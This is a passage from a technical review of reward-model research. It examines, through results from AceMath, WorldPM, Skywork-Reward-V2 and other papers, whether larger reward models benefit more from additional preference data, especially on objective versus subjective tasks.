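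Neither remedy worked everywhere. On the harder chat questions, the standard model lost 6.6 points under paraphrasing, and the models with the two remedies lost 6.8 and 6.4 points. Tamber and colleagues also saw little benefit from training with paraphrases. After they trained their reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, simple edits still succeeded on 92.7% of the rejected answers.

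*HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) comes closest to testing whether larger models benefit more from such examples. It pairs good answers with flawed ones of similar length, structure and tone. Some flawed answers cite invented authorities or leave out a necessary caveat. InternLM2's reward model chose the good answer in 70.0% of pairs at 1.8 billion parameters and 79.9% at 20 billion, a gain of 2.9 points per doubling in size. But a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model reached 82.8%.

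The team then trained each model further on a mixture of general preference pairs and targeted pairs that showed the flaws, and tested it on the three or four professional categories where it had done worst. With five general pairs for every targeted one, the smaller InternLM2 model improved from 58.9 to 62.5%, and the larger one from 73.2 to 75.4%. The larger model gained 1.4 points less, but both made roughly 8% fewer errors. Neither result suggests that the larger model was especially short of these examples. However, the categories differed between models, and the training set held only about 157 targeted pairs, so too little training may have kept both gains small.

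Liu and colleagues improved accuracy much more with the same targeted pairs, without further training. For each type of flaw, they took the pairs on which a reward model wrongly preferred the flawed answer and averaged the difference between its internal representations of the two answers to get a direction. They then reduced the influence of those directions on the final scoring layer. Accuracy on the same categories rose to 78.9% for the smaller InternLM2 model and 88.4% for the larger one, though the larger one lost 1.9 points on the remaining categories. Both models had already represented much of the difference between good and flawed answers, but their final layers had given it the wrong weight. For these failures, at least, using a few dozen well-chosen pairs this way improved accuracy more than an elevenfold increase in size.

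## AceMath and WorldPM: tasks with correct answers and matters of taste

Most of the tests so far checked whether a reward model agrees with the preferences of people or other language models. Mathematics, programming and factual questions allow a different test, because a program can check which answer is correct. Disagreement between annotators then hardly matters, so it is easier to see whether a larger reward model gains more from extra data. AceMath and WorldPM tested reward models of several sizes in this way. On hard questions with correct answers, the larger models gained more from extra data, as Quan's explanation predicts. WorldPM also tested matters of taste, and there the larger models did not gain more from extra data.

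### Easy and hard mathematics problems

*AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of mathematics models from NVIDIA, including reward models that pick out correct solutions. The training set has 356,000 problems with six solutions each. A program marked most solutions by comparing their final answers with reference answers from GPT-4o-mini. Every correct solution forms a preference pair with every incorrect one for the same problem, so a problem with three of each supplies nine pairs, and the whole dataset supplies up to 3.2 million. The labels don't depend on anyone's taste, though some are wrong because GPT-4o-mini makes mistakes and the program can reject a correct answer written in unusual notation.

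The team trained reward models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all from the Qwen2.5 family, for one epoch and tracked their accuracy during training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, every model improved steadily, and the larger ones were more accurate. On Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and the science questions in MMLU, which are much harder, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters hardly improved, while those with 14 and 32 billion gained more.

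The small models were limited by their size on the hard problems. To tell a sound olympiad solution from one with a subtle mistake, a reward model has to follow the argument. The label shows only which solution was right, so a model that can't follow the argument can learn little from the label except surface features such as length and layout, which don't reliably indicate correctness on new problems. The small models could presumably follow the arithmetic in GSM8K, so the extra examples helped there.

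The small reward models may have lacked mathematical knowledge as well as parameters. Liu, Chen and colleagues also trained models that write solutions, starting some from ordinary language models and others from versions that had been trained further on a large body of mathematical text. The extra training helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model most. With 72 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy only from 71.1% to 71.8%. A small reward model might therefore improve with more mathematical text even where more preference pairs don't help.

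On the hard benchmarks, the gap between small and large models widened during training. This is the positive interaction between size and data that Quan's explanation requires, although in a single pass the number of updates grows with the number of pairs. The team concluded that increasing model size helped most and that adding data helped less. The two findings are compatible, since the average benefit of data looks small if the smallest models get nothing from it.

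The team's final reward models had 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the gain from size varied widely across benchmarks even with plenty of data. In best-of-N sampling with eight solutions per problem, the smaller model picked a correct solution 67.4% of the time on average over seven benchmarks and the larger one 69.5%, a gain of about 0.6 points per doubling of the parameters. That is less than the 0.8 points in Quan's experiment, even though the team's dataset had 16 times as many problems as Quan had dialogues. The larger model's advantage was 6.2 points on MMLU's science questions and 3.1 on Minerva Math, but only 0.6 on GSM8K and 0.4 on College Math.

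The larger model could gain little on GSM8K, because only 98.9% of the problems had a correct solution among the eight and the smaller model already found one for 96.7%. This ceiling doesn't explain the small gain on College Math, where both models were about ten points below the best possible score. A small gain from size can clearly have causes other than the amount of data.

### Fifteen million pairs from Stack Exchange

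Human comparisons are too expensive to collect by the million, so Wang and colleagues used votes on public forums, as Askell and colleagues had done for their preference pretraining. For each question, they picked two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and treated the higher one as preferred. If the asker had accepted an answer, that counted as one more upvote.

WorldPM first compared three forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 preference pairs from each. The model trained on Stack Exchange reached 84.4% on RewardBench, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training on Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%. RewardBench also covers chat and safety, so what the model learned from votes on mathematics answers evidently carried over to other subjects.

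Forum votes look like noisy labels, which initially worried the team. It used an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model to remove pairs where that model preferred the answer with fewer votes. This filtering raised RewardBench accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% for Quora, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for Stack Exchange. Errors that another reward model could detect were therefore not limiting the Stack Exchange models much.

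For its main experiment, WorldPM collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them for one pass. All three used batches of 10,000 pairs and the same learning rate, which stayed constant after a warm-up.

Data and updates still grew together in the main experiment, but a side experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model partly separates them. The team fixed the number of updates at 256 and varied the batch size from 2,500 to 40,000, so the number of pairs ranged from 640,000 to 10.2 million. Larger batches consistently gave better results. Since the number of updates was fixed, the improvement came from the additional pairs, either because the model saw more varied examples or, as the team argues, because averaging over more pairs made each update more accurate. Changing the learning rate tenfold made little difference,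 so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to be a problem, at least at this size.

### Adversarial, objective and subjective tests

Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on 12 sets of test pairs from outside Stack Exchange. The adversarial tests contain well-written answers with a hidden flaw, such as a factual error or a reply to a slightly different question. The objective tests cover mathematics, programming, difficult factual questions and exact instructions, where answers can be right or wrong. The subjective tests use preferences from Chatbot Arena visitors, the trained annotators behind the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4.

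| Tests | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective | No improvement on any test | Falls slowly on two tests, rises on some harder ones | Falls on every test |
| Subjective | No lasting fall, and results differ clearly from the larger models | Levels off early or rises | Levels off early or rises, much like 7B |

On the adversarial tests, the loss fell as a power law of the number of pairs at every model size, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same percentage. The team suggests that reward models miss such flaws because they have had too little training data. That supports collecting more data, but small models benefited too, so the result doesn't show that larger ones were especially short of data.

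The objective tests show this. More data improved the 72-billion-parameter model on all six tests and the 1.5-billion-parameter model on none, so the difference between them grew. The 7-billion-parameter model was in between. Its loss fell a little on MBPP-Plus (short programming tasks) and IFEval (following exact instructions), but rose on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and HumanEvalPack (programming). A rising loss does not necessarily mean falling accuracy, but it does mean millions of extra pairs did not make the model's judgments on those tests more reliable.

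These results match AceMath's, even though AceMath used solutions that a program had checked and WorldPM used votes from the public. In both cases, small models gained almost nothing from extra data on hard questions, while large ones kept improving. The model size needed to benefit from more data depends on the task. A 1.5-billion-parameter model could improve on grade-school mathematics in AceMath but on none of WorldPM's objective tests.

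### A sudden drop at 12.6 million pairs

After about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped. At the same time, the gradient, which sets the direction and strength of each update, spiked and then quickly returned to normal. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model had learned a more general way of representing preferences, which might help it in new situations.

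If so, it would be a dramatic case of a large model needing more data. A developer who had stopped at 12 million pairs, hundreds of times as many as Quan's dialogues, would have missed it. Memorizing repeated examples probably didn't cause it, because the team used each pair only once.

The evidence is thin, though. The drop happened once, at one model size, about 1,260 updates into a run of 1,536. An unusual stretch of training data or an instability in the optimizer could also produce a spike and a sudden change in loss. Repeating the run with the pairs in a different order would help tell these explanations apart, because another drop at a similar point would rule out the data order.

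WorldPM also reports a relevant experiment in which copies of the 72-billion-parameter model, taken after 5, 10 and 15 million forum pairs, were each trained further on two standard preference datasets. Most of the benefit was present by 5 million pairs. Average accuracy on objective tests continued to rise, which the paper considers consistent with ordinary scaling, where each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data. If there had been a breakthrough at 12.6 million pairs, the last copy should have stood out, but the paper reports no such jump. The steady improvement is better evidence than the sudden drop that the large model could use more data.

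### Why the subjective curves stay flat

Wang and colleagues think their models' choices differed from the annotators' because of style. Chatbot Arena's visitors and GPT-4 often favor answers that are longer or have more formatting. The reward models also favored these answers at first, but less so as the models got larger and were trained on more pairs.

Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the held-out forum pairs in which the longer answer had more votes, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter answer did. It had learned that longer answers usually get more votes. Over the rest of training, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training pairs. To improve on the second group, the model had to learn signs of quality other than length.

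This improvement can count against a model on a test whose annotators reward length. Suppose annotators decide half the test pairs by content and half by length. If a reward model's accuracy rises from 70 to 80% on the first half and falls from 70 to 60% on the second, the overall score stays at 70%. Qwen's *WorldPM 72B*, the model card for the released reward model, explains in general terms that the curves are flat because a subjective score averages many qualities, and the model improves on some while moving away from the annotators on others.

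To check, the team removed the effect of style from the test results. For each pair, let D be the difference between the reward model's two scores and Z the differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. The team combined them as

R = αD + βZ

and used R in place of the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. It chose the weights α and β to predict the test labels as well as possible. The second term then accounts for the annotators' taste in style, so a reward model that ignores length no longer loses points for it.

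With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer2, and slightly worse on GPT-4's preferences. Style had therefore hidden part of the benefit of a larger model. But more data still brought no improvement. The team leaves the reason open, but suspects that forum voters and annotators also disagree about qualities other than length and formatting.

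Best-of-N sampling gave some support to this view. The team generated 256 answers to each prompt and had successive versions of the reward models choose one. A language model then judged the chosen answers on two benchmarks. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to look for concise answers, results improved up to about 10 million forum pairs, with the larger reward model well ahead. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is asked only which answer people would prefer, results with the larger model peaked at 0.6 million pairs. Whether more data appeared to help therefore depended heavily on the judge's instructions.

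Label noise could also flatten the curves. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compared seven reward models on RewardBench 2, where most questions have a correct answer, and on everyday questions where people's preferences differ. Accuracy ranged from 59.0 to 84.1% on RewardBench 2 but only from 60.0 to 68.7% on the everyday questions. The paper links the narrow range to the finding that annotators agree only 70 to 80% of the time. By the calculation used earlier for Quan's annotators, 70% agreement puts the label ceiling between 70 and 81.6%, so the best model on the everyday questions could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 points below it.

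Noise cannot be the whole explanation in creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 21 models on 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts whose quality differed only in subjective ways. Reward models that reason in writing before judging did about 30 points better than those that only output a score. A gap that large would not be possible if the labels were mostly noise. The usual score-only design may therefore be a larger obstacle here than model size or the amount of data, although the two groups also differed in their training.

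*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) concludes that a reward model's size does not reliably predict how well it judges for a particular user. InternLM2's reward model scored 66 to 75% in the benchmark's three domains with 7 billion parameters but only 63 to 67% with 20 billion. The 20-billion-parameter version also averaged 1.2 points lower on AceMath's mathematics tests, so the problem may be specific to that model, which makes this weak evidence about matters of taste in general.

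### The fine-tuning scores as a size-by-data grid

The forum experiment varied the number of pretraining pairs. Wang and colleagues also trained models on three ordinary preference datasets of very different sizes, with and without first pretraining on the forum pairs. The runs without forum pairs used two model sizes and three amounts of data, which comes close to the experiment needed to test Quan's explanation.

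HelpSteer2 supplied about 7,000 pairs, UltraFeedback about 100,000, and RLHFlow, a mixture of public datasets, about 800,000. The team trained for at least two epochs and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs from the same dataset. It published accuracy for each test after correcting for style. The table averages these figures over the eight objective and three subjective tests, for models that had not trained on forum votes.

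| Training pairs | Objective, 7B | Objective, 72B | Size gain | Subjective, 7B | Subjective, 72B | Size gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 67.3% | 69.7% | 2.4 points | 78.3% | 80.2% | 1.9 points |
| 100,000 | 68.1% | 72.2% | 4.1 points | 79.7% | 80.9% | 1.2 points |
| 800,000 | 72.4% | 78.1% | 5.7 points | 81.0% | 82.0% | 1.0 points |

On the objective tests, the accuracy gained from a larger model more than doubled as the data grew. Going from 7,000 to 800,000 pairs raised the smaller model's accuracy by 5.1 points and the larger model's by 8.4, an interaction of +3.3. A developer who had only the first row would see that a tenfold increase in size adds 2.4 points, or 0.7 per doubling of the parameters, and might give up on larger models. With the data in the last row, the same increase adds 1.7 points per doubling. This is the pattern Quan suggested.

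The average could hide one or two unusual tests, so the next table shows the gain from a larger model on each objective test, in percentage points. The first five tests come from the PPE benchmark.

| Objective test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs | Change from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 6.7 | 6.8 | 11.1 | +4.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 1.4 | 3.0 | 5.2 | +3.8 |
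| MATH | −1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | +1.5 |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | −1.7 | 5.3 | 7.2 | +9.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 | +1.7 |
| RM-Bench, programming | 3.1 | 8.1 | 6.8 | +3.7 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 2.1 | 1.6 | 11.3 | +9.2 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 8.6 | 4.0 | 1.6 | −7.0 |

The size gain grew on seven of the eight tests. The exception was RewardBench's reasoning questions, where the larger model already scored 96.7% after 7,000 pairs and had almost no room to improve, while the smaller model caught up as it saw more data. Without this test, the average size gain would rise from 1.5 to 6.3 points.

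Chance is unlikely to account for the whole effect. Averaging eight independent tests of 1,000 pairs each would reduce the standard error of the interaction from about 2.9 points to about 1.0, well below the interaction of 3.3. But this calculation covers only the choice of test questions, and each figure comes from a single training run. The interaction is also smaller without the correction for style, at +2.2 points, with the gain from size rising from 4.3 to 5.7 and then 6.4 points.

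On the subjective tests, the gain from size fell from 1.9 to 1.0 points, but this is not good evidence that the gap narrows, because almost all of the fall comes from the test that uses GPT-4's preferences, where the gain dropped from 3.4 to 0.6. On Chatbot Arena votes it rose slightly, from 1.4 to 2.0, and on RewardBench's chat questions every model scored above 97%. The subjective tests therefore seem to show no sign that the larger model is short of data. There is no sign of it in the adversarial tests either, where the gain was 3.5, 4.2 and 3.6 points, or in four safety tests, where it stayed between 0.6 and 0.8.

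This helps reconcile WorldPM with the earlier experiments. About four-fifths of Quan's dialogues were text creation, roleplay, chitchat and subjective questions, so one would expect little interaction there. Shen and colleagues likewise measured their narrowing gap on held-out pairs from the training datasets, where the labels mostly record what people or chatbots liked.

Quan's comparison was also too small to detect an effect of this strength. In WorldPM's objective scores, the gain from a larger model grew by about half a point each time the data doubled. That rate would produce an interaction of only about one point over the 2.6 doublings and slightly narrower range of model sizes in Quan's comparison, even if every test pair had been objective.

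### What the forum pairs add

The runs that began with 15 million pairs from forum votes provide a second test. If 7,000 pairs are too few to bring out a large model's abilities, the forum pairs should help it more than they help a small model. The table shows how much they raised average accuracy on the objective tests.

| Training pairs after the forum votes | Added at 7B | Added at 72B | Size gain with forum votes |
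|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 2.6 points | 5.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 100,000 | 2.1 points | 3.3 points | 5.3 points |
| 800,000 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points | 4.9 points |

Training on forum votes before HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs helped the larger model twice as much as the smaller one. The difference is clearest on the programming test MBPP-Plus. After training on HelpSteer2 alone, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 70.5%, slightly below the 72.2% of the model a tenth its size. With the forum votes first, the larger model scored 78.8% and the smaller one 73.6%. The larger model could already judge programs better, but training on 7,000 general comparisons was not enough for its scores to reflect that ability.

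The advantage shrank with 100,000 pairs and reversed with 800,000, presumably because the larger model had already learned from the larger dataset much of what it could learn from the forum votes. The last column fits this explanation. The gain from size was about five points for every dataset with forum votes, but depended heavily on the amount of ordinary preference data without them. A shortage of preference data had been hiding the benefit of size, and either forum votes or more ordinary preference data could make up for it.

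This comparison is cleaner than the previous one in that both models received the same forum pairs and then the same 7,000 comparisons, so the interaction doesn't depend on comparing different preference datasets. But the forum stage also added 1,536 updates, while HelpSteer2 provides only about 55 per epoch. The larger model may therefore have benefited partly because HelpSteer2 alone gave it too few updates.

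On the subjective tests, training on the forum votes before the 7,000 pairs added 1.4 points to the smaller model's score and 1.2 to the larger one's, so again the larger model showed no special need for data. Wang and colleagues did get better results on one matter of taste, creative writing, when they used their reward models to train a policy. Starting a 72-billion-parameter reward model from the forum votes raised the policy's score from 73.5 to 78.1. They tried only one size of reward model, so the result doesn't show whether a smaller one would have benefited equally.

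### Three datasets with different contents

The grid's main weakness is that its three datasets differ in content and labelling as well as size. Trained annotators labelled HelpSteer2, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of RLHFlow, which add up to about 796,000 pairs. About 340,000 come from UltraFeedback and 162,000 from UltraInteract, a collection of correct and incorrect reasoning steps. The rest include forum posts, safety comparisons and general conversations.

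A fifth of the largest dataset therefore trains the kind of judgment that the objective tests measure. This may be why the size gain on RM-Bench's mathematics questions was about two points with 7,000 and 100,000 pairs, but 11.3 points with RLHFlow. AceMath's curves suggest that a large model can learn more than a small one from such examples. If so, 800,000 pairs of casual conversation might not have increased the size gain.

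Other results also show how much a dataset's contents matter. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on a mixture with added mathematics, programming and safety pairs scored 86.4% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, while an older 13-billion-parameter model trained on a narrower mixture scored 62.4%. The paper attributes the improvement to the added pairs and a stronger starting model. In WorldPM's grid, accuracy on GPT-4's harmlessness judgments was about nine points lower with RLHFlow than with HelpSteer2 at 72 billion parameters, and ten points lower at 7 billion, although RLHFlow has over a hundred times as many pairs.

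The larger dataset also contains less new material than its number of pairs suggests. UltraFeedback has four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues formed up to two pairs per prompt for their 100,000-pair dataset, while RLHFlow uses every comparison in which the scores differ enough. According to the figures in *RLHF Workflow*, RLHFlow's sources contain about 323,000 prompts, so it has eight times as many pairs as the UltraFeedback dataset but only about five times as many prompts.

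The amount of training differed too. Two epochs take about 110 updates on HelpSteer2, with batches of 128 pairs, and more than 3,000 on RLHFlow, with batches of 512. If the 72-billion-parameter model was still improving when its HelpSteer2 run ended, some of the growth in the gain from model size reflects longer training.

A better experiment would train both model sizes on random samples of 7,000 and 100,000 pairs from RLHFlow, repeating the smaller sample until the number of updates matched. If the larger model's advantage on objective tests still grew with the larger sample, that would show that the number of distinct pairs mattered. Running the experiment again without the reasoning pairs would show whether the larger model needed more data in general or only more examples of reasoning.

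Even in its strongest form, the result may matter less to developers than it first appears. Wang and colleagues point out that programs can now check many answers in mathematics and programming, so developers depend less on reward models there. Developers still need reward models for matters of taste, where the team expects better annotation and ways of modelling preferences to help more than additional preference pairs.

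## Adding data by curation and without human labels

Several recent projects have enlarged preference datasets without buying millions of new human comparisons. Skywork AI cleaned a huge pool of public pairs with a little human work, while other teams built pairs from web pages or generated them with a language model. None of these projects was designed to test whether larger models gain most from extra pairs, as Quan's explanation predicts, but in several cases their scores can be used to compare small and large models before and after the data grew.

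### From 40 million public pairs to 26 million

The pool behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* holds 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote the prompts, the answers or both in over 99% of the pairs. The team sorted the pool in two stages.

Stage 1 ran for eight rounds and covered fewer than a million pairs. Language models first noted each pair's task type, how controversial the choice was and what a user would want from the answer. Annotators then checked some of the pairs. They could use these notes, search engines and chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves. They threw out pairs they could not decide on.

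In each round, the team trained a reward model on the pairs that language models had labelled, then tested it on the human-checked pairs to find where it was wrong or unsure. For every human-checked pair that the model got wrong, the team fetched eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. When the model was right, the team fetched 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the human choice. A probability of 0.9 brought in one new pair, and 0.6 brought in four. A panel of language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in their instructions as examples.

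Stage 2 needed no further human work. A pair stayed in the dataset only if its existing label matched the choice of a reward model trained solely on human-checked pairs, and also matched the choice of either the best Stage 1 model or the panel. This left 26 million pairs.

Fewer than 20 annotators checked 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 100,000 pairs, or 0.4% of the final dataset, although the paper gives only an upper limit of 500,000.

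### More data with and without human guidance

The team tracked average benchmark scores through Stage 1 on an early version of the dataset. Each score in the table comes from a reward model trained on all the pairs accumulated by that point.

| Treatment of the added pairs | Start | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
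| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, and rejected pairs added with labels reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

In Stage 2, adding another 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the score above the starting model's, while adding curated pairs produced the largest improvements of the whole project. The last row draws on the same pool as the first, so a flat curve can mean that the added pairs were poor, even when the reward model could still benefit from more data.

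The human contribution also depended on how the annotators worked. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their checks raised the average score by 0.4 points. With notes on each pair, the gain was 1.1 points. The full procedure, which let the same annotators check answers with search engines and chatbots, raised the score by 3.2 points, eight times the original gain. Before curation, the quality of the labels limited these reward models as much as the amount of data did.

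### Small models against much larger ones

The team trained eight reward models on the 26 million pairs and, for one of them, added reversed pairs from the discarded pool. The table compares them with two of the best older models. The last column gives results on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench, hardest pairs |
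|---|---|---|---|
| New, from Qwen3 | 0.6B | 70.9% | 54.8% |
| New, from Qwen3 | 1.7B | 75.2% | 59.7% |
| New, from Qwen3 | 4B | 77.8% | 67.9% |
| New, from Qwen3 | 8B | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| New, from Llama 3.2 | 1B | 72.3% | 57.8% |
| New, from Llama 3.2 | 3B | 77.1% | 67.8% |
| New, from Llama 3.1 | 8B | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| New, from Llama 3.1, with reversed pairs | 8B | 88.6% | 93.5% |
| Skywork's earlier model, from Gemma 2 | 27B | 71.2% | 42.1% |
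| INF-ORM, from Llama 3.1 | 70B | 73.8% | 54.0% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the older 70-billion-parameter one on average and on five of the seven benchmarks. On the hardest RM-Bench pairs, even the smallest new model did slightly better than INF-ORM, which is over a hundred times larger. INF-ORM's size evidently did little to protect it from errors caused by attractive style, while better training data was enough to protect an 8-billion-parameter model.

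Volume accounts for only part of this. In an earlier run, an 8-billion-parameter model overtook the 70-billion-parameter one after about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million then available. The older large models therefore seem to have been limited more by the quality of their pairs than by the number. But small models also improved with the new data, so the fact that they outperformed larger ones does not show that the benefit of better data depends on model size. Testing that would require training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same 26 million pairs, and the team stopped at 9 billion parameters because of the cost.

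### Whether the gap widened

Some base models appear twice in the results, once in a reward model trained on older data and once in a reward model trained on the curated pairs, which allows a rough test.

| Base model | Average with older data | Average with 26 million curated pairs | Data gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 65.8% | 74.0% | 8.2 points |
| Qwen2, then Qwen2.5, 7B | 67.2% | 75.4% | 8.2 points |
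| Llama 3.1, 8B | 69.1% | 85.8% | 16.7 points |

Llama gained twice as much as the much smaller Gemma model, as Quan's explanation would predict. But Qwen is almost as large as Llama and gained no more than Gemma. In these results, the choice of base model seems to matter at least as much as model size. The two new 8-billion-parameter models are further evidence of this, since they were trained on identical pairs but finished 6.5 points apart.

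Among Gemma 2 models trained on older data, the 27-billion-parameter model led the 2-billion-parameter one by 5.4 points. A 9-billion-parameter model would presumably have scored between them, so its lead over the smallest would have been at most about 5 points. With the curated pairs, the 9-billion-parameter model leads the smallest by 8.8 points, so the gap between small and large models probably widened by three points or more.

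This gives some support to Quan's explanation, but different teams trained the two older Gemma models in different ways. The new data also differ in content from the old. About three-quarters of the new pairs concern questions with an objective answer, the kind where the larger models in AceMath and WorldPM gained most from extra data. The evidence is unclear on Chatbot Arena votes, which record taste. The larger Gemma model now leads by 9.0 points on these votes, but its earlier lead was either 3.9 or 8.2 points, depending on which of the paper's two results tables one uses.

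Extra updates probably don't explain the gains. The team raised the batch size from 256 pairs to 10,240, which cut the number of updates 40-fold, and saw no change in final performance.

### Preference pairs from web pages

*Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) uses no human preference labels. It cuts mathematical web pages into passages of 1,536 tokens, each split into a 512-token beginning and a 1,024-token continuation. The beginning is the prompt, its true continuation is the preferred answer, and the continuations of the other passages in the same batch are the rejected answers. A batch of 32 passages therefore yields 32 × 31, or 992, preference pairs. Such noisy labels can make a reward model overconfident, so an extra term in the loss keeps the scores close to zero.

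The training data totaled 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 passages. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved steadily during training and, at its best, had gained 7.7 points on RewardBench 2. It gained 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety, though it had no special training on safety. With batches of eight passages instead of 32, the average gain was only 1.0 point. Smaller batches give more updates but fewer comparisons from the same text, so the larger gain depended on the extra comparisons.

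Training also needed wrong continuations that were difficult to spot. When Fan and colleagues split passages only at the ends of sentences, the gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. They think this is because splitting this way discarded many passages, so the remaining ones in a batch came from unrelated pages and the wrong continuations were easy to spot.

| Starting model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
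|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 60.0% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 65.6% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned, 3B | 70.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned, 7B | 73.8% | 57.0% |

Larger models had higher final scores in both families, but Fan and colleagues do not report how much each size improved, and the instruction-tuned models started well above the others. Their one remark on the subject is that larger batches, and so more comparisons, brought the instruction-tuned models minimal further gain, which counts against Quan's explanation. They therefore trained the 7-billion-parameter model with batches of only eight.

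Web text worked better as preparation for training on human preferences. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model directly on a mixture of public preference datasets raised its RewardBench 2 score by 6.5 points. The same mixture added 10.4 points when the model had first been trained on web pages. Training first on WorldPM's forum votes had a similar effect on models later trained on only a few thousand comparisons, and the larger model benefited most. Fan and colleagues tested training on web pages first with only one model size.

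*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) pretrains a reward model without human labels by training it to give higher scores to pairs of answers that come from the same policy. It reports scaling laws for this training, but a scaling law can hold without any interaction between model size and data, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

### Artificial copies of a thousand pairs

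*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) offers developers with very little data a way to generate new preference pairs without writing any text. A language model represents each answer as a list of numbers (4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B). A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress this list to 16 numbers and reconstruct it. Adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers before reconstruction produces a representation like that of a slightly different answer. The method pairs noisy copies of preferred answers with noisy copies of rejected ones. A small scoring network then trains on the original and new pairs, while the language model stays fixed.

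The team started with 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset. Each reward model chose the best of 16 answers, and a separate Skywork reward model scored the choice. The average score rose from 1.43 to 1.86 when artificial pairs doubled the dataset, to 1.94 at four times the original size and to 2.20 at eight times. With only 100 original pairs, quadrupling the dataset raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. The method still helped with 50,000 original pairs.

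For comparison, the team added newly written answers to the dataset and trained all of the language model's parameters on the result. The next table shows how much six base models gained from quadrupling the dataset.

| Base model | Score with 1,000 pairs, full training | Gain from written answers | Score with 1,000 pairs, small network | Gain from noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
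| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Mistral, 7B | 1.36 | 0.25 | 1.31 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.24 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.49 | 0.29 | 1.43 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 1.32 | 0.42 | 1.27 | 0.78 |

The largest model gained the most from both methods. Within the Qwen family, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters added 0.08 with 1,000 pairs. When the dataset was four times larger, the same increase in model size added 0.25 with written answers and 0.43 with noisy copies. A developer with only 1,000 pairs would have seen almost no benefit from the larger model, which is very close to the situation Quan described.

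The noisy copies cannot show that the large model was undertrained, because none of its parameters changed. The written answers are better evidence. However, each base model probably wrote the 16 answers to choose from, and there may be more to gain from choosing well among a larger model's answers. The table has no error bars, but repeated runs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model varied by about 0.06, so the 0.17 increase in Qwen's size gain with written answers could partly be chance. These experiments also used 1,000 to 4,000 pairs, well below Quan's 21,680 dialogues, and in Askell and colleagues' experiments the large models' extra need for data was already shrinking at 5,000.

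Tao and colleagues offer a proof that their method helps whenever there are enough original pairs, but it contains an error. With N original pairs and unlimited copies, their upper bound on the reward model's error is a multiple of the bound without copies. With the constants they estimate, the multiple is

0.37 × N^0.24.

Copies tighten the upper bound on error when this multiple is below 1, which requires fewer than 66 original pairs. The paper reverses the inequality and concludes that the method needs more than 66. At 1,000 pairs the multiple is about 1.9, so the theory gives no reason to expect the experimental gains. The gains may still be real, since a looser upper bound does not mean a larger error.

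### The data behind current open reward models

Skywork's dataset of 26 million pairs is unusually large. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 examples, mostly from Skywork's earlier dataset and UltraFeedback. *RRC* (2026) used 40,500 comparisons from HelpSteer3 to train models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. InternLM2's reward models, which have up to 20 billion parameters, were trained on 2.4 million examples.

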